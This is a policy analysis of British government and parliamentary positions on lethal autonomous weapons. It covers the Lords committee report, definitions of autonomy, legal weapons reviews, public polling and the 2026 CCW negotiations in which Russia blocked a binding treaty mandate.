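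Taddeo went further than Sharkey and told the committee that unpredictability is intrinsic to AI, so better knowledge of the systems would not remove it. She had in mind systems that learn and adapt, surroundings that prompt unforeseen behaviour, and adversaries who tamper with a system too subtly to be noticed. Her argument is strongest for weapons that keep learning after deployment. A weapon with fixed software is easier to test, though it can still behave unexpectedly on a new battlefield.

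Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, classes cheap anti-personnel autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction because they don't need a person to operate each one. Ten thousand rifles kill on a large scale only if ten thousand people carry them, but a small group could launch as many autonomous weapons as it could afford and select the victims by age, sex or ethnicity. This argument gets stronger as the weapons improve. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, reminded the House of Lords of Russell's 2021 Reith lecture on the subject and called the scenario "chilling".

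Events have supported Russell on price and availability. The Lords committee warned that commercial drones and open-source software could let non-state groups build autonomous weapons from civilian parts. The war in Ukraine has given armies a strong reason to remove the human operator. As Attlee explained, each side jams the radio links to the other's drones, and a drone that can pick its own targets doesn't need one. The war is weaker evidence that a handful of people could launch a massacre, because most of the small attack drones used in it have each needed a pilot.

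It is less clear that Russell's argument supports the treaty that campaigners propose. Terrorist groups won't sign it or be affected by rules about how armies supervise their weapons. The ban on systems that target people would help more, especially if it stopped companies from making and selling such systems. In its reply to the Lords, the UK Government said it would limit the spread of sensitive technologies through existing non-proliferation and export-control regimes where appropriate.

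The treaty may also not cover the AI targeting software reportedly used in Gaza. Campaigners and peers cited Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly identified thousands of people as targets. Baroness Hodgson, a member of the committee, told the Lords that each target reportedly received 20 seconds' consideration. Panellists at the Westminster meeting that followed the 2025 defence review agreed that a person with only seconds to approve a target does not have meaningful control. But Lavender recommends targets and people order the strikes, so it appears to fall outside the campaign's category of weapons that fire without an immediate human command. The reports from Gaza support the fear that human control can become a formality, but a treaty confined to autonomous weapons might do little to prevent that.

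### "Proceed with Caution"

The House of Lords set up its AI in Weapon Systems Committee in January 2023, at Clement-Jones's suggestion. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) reports that the committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. Lord Lisvane, a crossbencher, chaired it, and its members included a former Defence Secretary (Lord Browne) and a former head of the armed forces (Lord Houghton). Drone Wars UK, which had given evidence, considered the panel part of the political and military establishment, so its conclusions were hard to dismiss as those of campaigners.

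Campaigners had some influence on the inquiry but were unhappy with parts of it. Richard Moyes of Article 36 told the committee in June that Britain should join the autumn's General Assembly resolution, which Britain later voted for. Article 36 complained in *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems* that only one session would question a minister, and that the minister was responsible for procurement. Houghton, by contrast, later described some of the expert witnesses as "technical doom-mongers" and said that others seemed to make their living by turning a practical problem of battlefield management into an ethical one.

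The committee published its report, "Proceed with Caution", on 1 December 2023. It called for "a swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons and wanted Britain to lead the effort. It said states should agree on what makes a system compliant with international humanitarian law, with human moral agency at the centre, and that "non-compliant systems should be prohibited".

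The committee did not say that the instrument should be binding. In the summary of UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), it names a legally binding treaty and non-binding measures as possible outcomes, remarks that "each approach has its advocates", and treats speed as more important than form. The sentence about prohibition does not require a treaty, because IHL already forbids the use of weapons that cannot comply with it, and a declaration could restate that ban and list the systems it covers. Minor therefore stretched the report when she cited its call for British leadership in support of a treaty. The committee did, however, reject the view that existing law is enough without a new instrument of any kind.

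The government rejected the recommendation in February 2024, saying that IHL was sufficient and the expert group was the right place for talks.

Lisvane gave this reply "two cheers" when the Lords debated the report on 19 April. He welcomed its commitment to meaningful human control and its promise of more openness about ethical advice. He regretted that ministers would not commit to an instrument, and said the reports from Gaza showed how urgent one was. Lord Mitchell, a Labour member of the committee, called the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong".

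Other members of the committee doubted its recommendation or wanted to go further. Hamilton admitted that he did not support the passage on international law as much as a signatory of the report should. He was "absolutely certain that nothing whatever is going to happen on this front". Clement-Jones asked whether ministers would answer the call from the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross for a binding instrument by 2026, and how new law could threaten British defence. The minister said he did not have time to go into the details and would write to him.

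Hamilton's prediction has held up fairly well. States have agreed on a set of elements and a mandate to work on a possible accord by 2028, but they have not made any new law.

Baroness Anderson, who spoke for Labour three months before it took office in July 2024, asked how the ministry would keep humans accountable and whether it would at least adopt an agreed framework in place of a definition. She did not ask for a treaty, and her speech gave little reason to expect that Labour would reverse the policy in government.

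### What British opinion polls show

In a 2013 YouGov poll of the British public, 44% supported Britain signing an international agreement to ban fully autonomous weapons, 27% opposed it and 30% didn't know. Liberal Democrat voters supported it by 61% to 21%, while UKIP supporters split almost evenly. YouGov's article describes the weapons as able to make combat decisions without human commands. It does not give the sample size or name a sponsor.

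In a later poll, Ipsos asked about using the weapons and did not mention a treaty. For *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019), it surveyed 1,001 people in Great Britain online between 26 November and 7 December 2018. Human Rights Watch commissioned the survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Ipsos explained that the weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked people how they felt about their use in war. In Britain 54% were opposed, compared with an average of 61% across all 26 countries. Another 21% of British respondents were in favour, which leaves about a quarter unsure.

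Of the British opponents, 77% said that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 60% were worried about technical failures (respondents could choose more than one reason). The moral objection is closer to the dignity argument than to Sharkey's, and it suggests that more accurate weapons would not persuade all of these opponents.

Two other polls for the campaign add little about Britain. In October 2019 YouGov asked people in ten European countries, not including Britain, whether their own country should work towards an international ban. Stop Killer Robots' *New European poll shows 73% favour banning killer robots* reports that 73% were in favour. In December 2020 Ipsos surveyed 28 countries, repeating its question about the use of these weapons, and found 62% opposed, but Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains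 strong* (2021) does not give a separate British figure.

Amnesty International UK's *Killer robots* used the 2018 results to argue that states blocking a ban were "totally out of step with public opinion". The British figures don't support a claim that strong, because someone can dislike these weapons and still agree with the government that existing law is enough, or fear that enemies would ignore a treaty. The 2013 question avoids this problem, but it is 13 years old, and it offered a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons, which is simpler than the mixture of bans and rules that campaigners now propose. Neither British poll asked people to choose between a treaty and a non-binding agreement, or told them that Russia might refuse to sign. The Ministry of Defence is unlikely to run such a poll, since it told the Lords committee that it does not usually poll the public.

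## Where the two sides part: definitions, weapons reviews and states that refuse to join

A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to define the weapons it covers. For about a decade the Ministry of Defence used a definition that almost no weapon could meet, and since 2022 it has had no definition.

### Which weapons count

The ministry first defined autonomous systems in 2011, in a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. To qualify, a system had to be able to understand "higher level intent and direction" and choose its own actions to achieve the desired result. The ministry added that such a machine would in effect be self-aware. In new doctrine in 2017, it kept the test of higher-level intent and classed simpler machines as "automated". These follow preset rules when their sensors detect something, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what they will do.

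In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence, separate from the later one on weapons, called the Ministry of Defence's definition of autonomous weapons "clearly out of step" with those most other governments used. It said this limited Britain's part in the international debate and asked for a new definition by the end of the year. The ministry replied that it had no plans to change the old one.

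The 2023 weapons committee then wrote two definitions of its own. A system is "fully" autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can find, choose and attack targets with "lethal force" and needs nothing more from its operator. It is "partially" autonomous if it makes only some of the decisions itself, for example when identifying or engaging a target. The definition a government chooses makes a great difference, as three weapons show.

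| Weapon | Ministry of Defence, 2017 | Lords committee, 2023 | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Automated | Fully autonomous | Autonomous |
| Brimstone missile searching an area for tanks | Automated | Fully autonomous | Autonomous |
| Remotely piloted drone whose crew picks the target and fires | Not autonomous | Not fully autonomous, perhaps partially | Not autonomous |

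In automatic mode, Phalanx follows rules without understanding anyone's intent, so the 2017 definition excludes it. The Red Cross definition clearly includes it. The Lords definition does too, unless shooting down a missile doesn't count as "lethal force".

Brimstone is a British anti-tank missile that can use its own radar to search for vehicles in an area the pilot has chosen. A drone may count as "partially" autonomous if its software helps the crew classify vehicles. That category could include a large share of modern weapons.

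Under the 2017 definition, ministers could promise never to build autonomous weapons even though the Navy had, since the 1980s, carried a weapon that met the Red Cross's definition. The 2017 definition also referred to understanding higher-level intent, which a current AI model arguably does when it turns a loosely worded order into a detailed plan. Planning software that fires nothing might therefore now come closer to meeting that definition than a gun that fires automatically.

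The UK Government rejected the Lords committee's definitions in February 2024 and said it did not intend to adopt any "official or operative definition" at that time, mainly because it feared that a definition would become the start of a ban. It also objected that the committee had defined weapons by what they could do, regardless of the controls their users applied.

The second objection is stronger because a definition based on capability would cover Phalanx even when a ship's crew sets it to fire only with a person's authorisation. Drafters could solve this by basing the definition on the mode in use. The first objection is weaker because a treaty can define a broad class of weapons and ban only a few of them, as the campaigners propose.

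Britain has since accepted a text that does much of what the ministry feared. The expert group's consensus report of September 2026 includes a "characterisation" of lethal autonomous weapons. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries backed the text. That is the whole membership of the CCW, including Britain.

The expert group's draft from the previous December, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), described a combination of weapons and components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still falls in this category if a person has set its target parameters or if its users fire it only at objects. The chair's team had also deleted a definition of "lethal", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The final wording seems close to the draft's, since the version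 Bot Mutiny quotes from the Guardian also refers to weapons "capable of" doing these things.

In September the chair clarified a difficult phrase for delegates, saying that a weapon that chooses for itself among targets of a given class falls within the characterisation, according to a United Nations transcript. He distinguished this from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves. The characterisation would therefore seem to include Phalanx in automatic mode and a Brimstone sent to find any tank in a valley. It might not include a Brimstone fired at a column of tanks that the pilot has already identified.

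The ministry's 2024 refusal to adopt a definition still formally stands, because no government has to copy the agreed definition into national policy. But its main reason for refusing has largely gone, because states have now agreed on a definition based on capability. That definition is the obvious starting point for any instrument they write. Britain can no longer keep a definition out of the talks, though it can still argue about what the instrument should ban.

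Reaching agreement meant dropping some safeguards. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian negotiators removed provisions on ethics and oversight.

### What a weapons review can prove

The government relies on weapons reviews to prevent British forces from using unlawful weapons. According to a description the Ministry of Defence published in 2016, military lawyers from all three services carry out the reviews at its doctrine centre in Shrivenham. They advise at the main decision points in a purchase, so that the ministry doesn't spend years on a weapon it cannot lawfully use, and again before the weapon enters service.

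The lawyers study how the weapon works, how its users plan to use it and how it performed in tests. They first ask whether a treaty or customary law already bans it. If not, they ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can direct it at a military target, and whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. They also consider where the law is heading, because a weapon may stay in service for decades. Lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon bought today ought therefore to consider the September 2026 text.

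The ministry publishes its review procedure but not the results. The 2023 committee therefore asked the government to show Parliament that its reviews worked for AI weapons, especially those that keep learning after deployment, and to set thresholds that would trigger a new review.

The UK Government replied that weapons reviews are not "review and release" events, and that a new review would be appropriate if an update made "material changes to the nature" of a weapon. It admitted that learning systems might change their behaviour and that the review procedure would have to adapt. It did not set a threshold. For evidence, it referred Parliament to what it had already told the committee, partly in private briefings.

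"Material changes" is open to interpretation. A drone that recognises and attacks tanks might retrain its software every week on new footage. Its nature is arguably the same, because it still attacks tanks. But if retraining raises the share of tractors it mistakes for tanks from one in a thousand to one in fifty, the original review no longer describes the weapon in use. The ministry could require a new review whenever the error rate passes a set figure, or when commanders want to use the drone on a new kind of terrain. It could publish such a rule without revealing much about any particular weapon.

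Even a weapon with fixed software is expensive to test properly. If it makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it mistakes a tractor for a tank less than once in a thousand encounters, they need roughly 3,000 error-free encounters in battlefield-like conditions. In principle, they must start again after any software update that affects recognition. Simulation makes trials cheaper, but it cannot include every trick an enemy will think of. The committee also warned that the ministry may be unable to inspect the training data behind models it buys from outside suppliers.

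Lawyers reviewing a weapon assess whether people can use it lawfully in the way they expect to use it. The law doesn't require certainty about how the weapon will behave in every setting, so an unpredictable weapon might pass for use on the open sea and fail for use in a town. The lawyers can attach limits to their approval, but a commander still has to judge each attack. Passing a review is therefore weak evidence that any particular attack is lawful, and the government accepts that reviews alone do not govern how weapons are used.

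The ministry added more rules in November 2024, when it published Joint Service Publication 936, its directive on "dependable" AI throughout defence, including weapons. It requires the main branches of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams to assess ethical risks and send the more serious ones up for approval. This should make it clearer who has to act when a system starts to behave differently. But the directive is internal policy that the ministry can rewrite without asking Parliament, and it does not provide the public demonstration that the Lords wanted.

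British reviews also apply only to British weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires more than 170 states to review new weapons, but researchers know of perhaps two dozen at most that do so systematically. The United States never joined the protocol but does carry out reviews. No international body checks whether states review their weapons, and states don't have to report what they do.

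States' record on weapons reviews is a problem for both sides. The government says existing law is enough, but most states seem to neglect its most important check on a new weapon before it enters service. Campaigners want binding rules, but the duty to carry out these reviews has already been binding for almost half a century. A treaty that merely repeated the duty would probably achieve little. Requiring states to report on their review procedures would add something, and so would the voluntary sharing of lessons that Britain favours, at least for governments that are willing to review weapons but lack the lawyers and engineers to do it.

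### A treaty without Russia or the United States

In November 2026 the CCW's Review Conference had to decide whether to start treaty negotiations that would include all the main military powers. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. It provided for 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a "draft protocol". This gave states a year longer than the Irish-led plan (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

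Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on disarmament, favours a treaty. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording at the conference almost hour by hour. Russia held up the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol".

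On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared, but nobody seemed sure what the term meant. That night the majority dropped the word "protocol" and offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still included the words "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

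The American role is less clear. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia, but diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, were seeking a consensus statement. The United States had also proposed taking five years to sort out a mandate, according to Bot Mutiny.

At the September preparatory meeting for the conference, Britain's delegate asked for a new mandate that "can command broad support", builds on the expert group's results and allows "meaningful progress". According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate did not mention negotiations or say whether the outcome should be binding. Britain then did not join the Irish-led call, and the Guardian counted it among the states that resisted being bound.

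Løvold does not mention Britain among the delegations that weakened the text, and Britain was not one of the five states that voted in October against a UN resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". So Britain does not appear to have led the obstruction. But it had not asked for a treaty, and Russia's objections were enough to stop one without its help.

The government wants talks that include Russia, but the conference showed that such talks may produce little. The Guardian reported that the CCW had passed no new weapons law for 30 years. That is slightly unfair, since the CCW adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003. Britain ratified that protocol only in November 2024, according to the UK government's *Working paper* (2025).

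Britain has twice joined a weapons ban that does not include the United States, Russia or China, first the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines and then the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Gordon Brown, then prime minister, gave up the last British cluster munitions only during the final conference in Dublin, although the army had wanted to keep some. The 2008 treaty allows joint operations with states that have not joined, so British forces can still fight alongside Americans.

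The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions influenced some states that did not join them. The United States, for example, hardly used anti-personnel mines between the Gulf War of 1991 and the war in Ukraine. But the treaties did not restrain Russia, which has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine. The United States later sent both to Ukraine.

In 2025 several of Russia's neighbours decided that such restraint had become too dangerous. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March, the first state to do so. That year Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland also gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. The withdrawals are the best evidence for the ministry's fear of facing an enemy who has not signed. Four of the five also sponsor the non-binding draft articles on autonomous weapons that Britain supports, so Britain's closest partners on this subject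 include some of the governments that have grown most doubtful about bans.

The withdrawals also suggest that a treaty need not bind its members permanently. Each government could lawfully leave the landmine treaty after six months' notice, although a state that is at war when the notice runs out must wait until the fighting ends. Britain did not follow them. In a 2025 working paper, it acknowledged that more states would soon have only the CCW's weaker landmine rules to follow, but still urged others to join both bans. In July 2026 it was still helping to prepare the cluster munition treaty's next review, and in its *Statement by the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2026) it asked for careful wording on recent use. British governments evidently think a ban can be worth having without Russia or the United States.

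Autonomous weapons are a harder case for a treaty than landmines. Inspectors can count mines and watch engineers destroy them, but a software update may be all that separates a piloted drone from an autonomous one. Britain could also give up mines without losing much military capability, but drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio links may matter far more in its next war.

If Britain wanted a treaty outside the CCW, it could join a group of willing states, as it did with landmines, or work through the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a text by majority vote. The most useful precedent for going through the Assembly is the Arms Trade Treaty, which Britain originally co-sponsored. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus in March 2013, supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days with Britain voting in favour. In 2017, however, Britain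 boycotted the Assembly's negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban. Whether British governments have objected to majority voting has therefore depended mainly on whether they agreed with the majority.

Public opinion would probably not stop the UK from backing a treaty. Løvold reports that in October 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a Dynata survey in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The figure warrants some caution because the institute campaigns for such a treaty and "AI weapons" is a wider category than autonomous weapons.

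Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) have argued that states need not choose between binding and non-binding rules. The CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war already combines legal duties with an annex of voluntary good practice. An agreement on autonomous weapons could likewise combine a binding ban on the weapons that Britain already considers unlawful with voluntary guidance on time limits and testing, which armies could revise as the technology changed. Russia rejected even a mixed instrument in November because it would not agree to negotiate.
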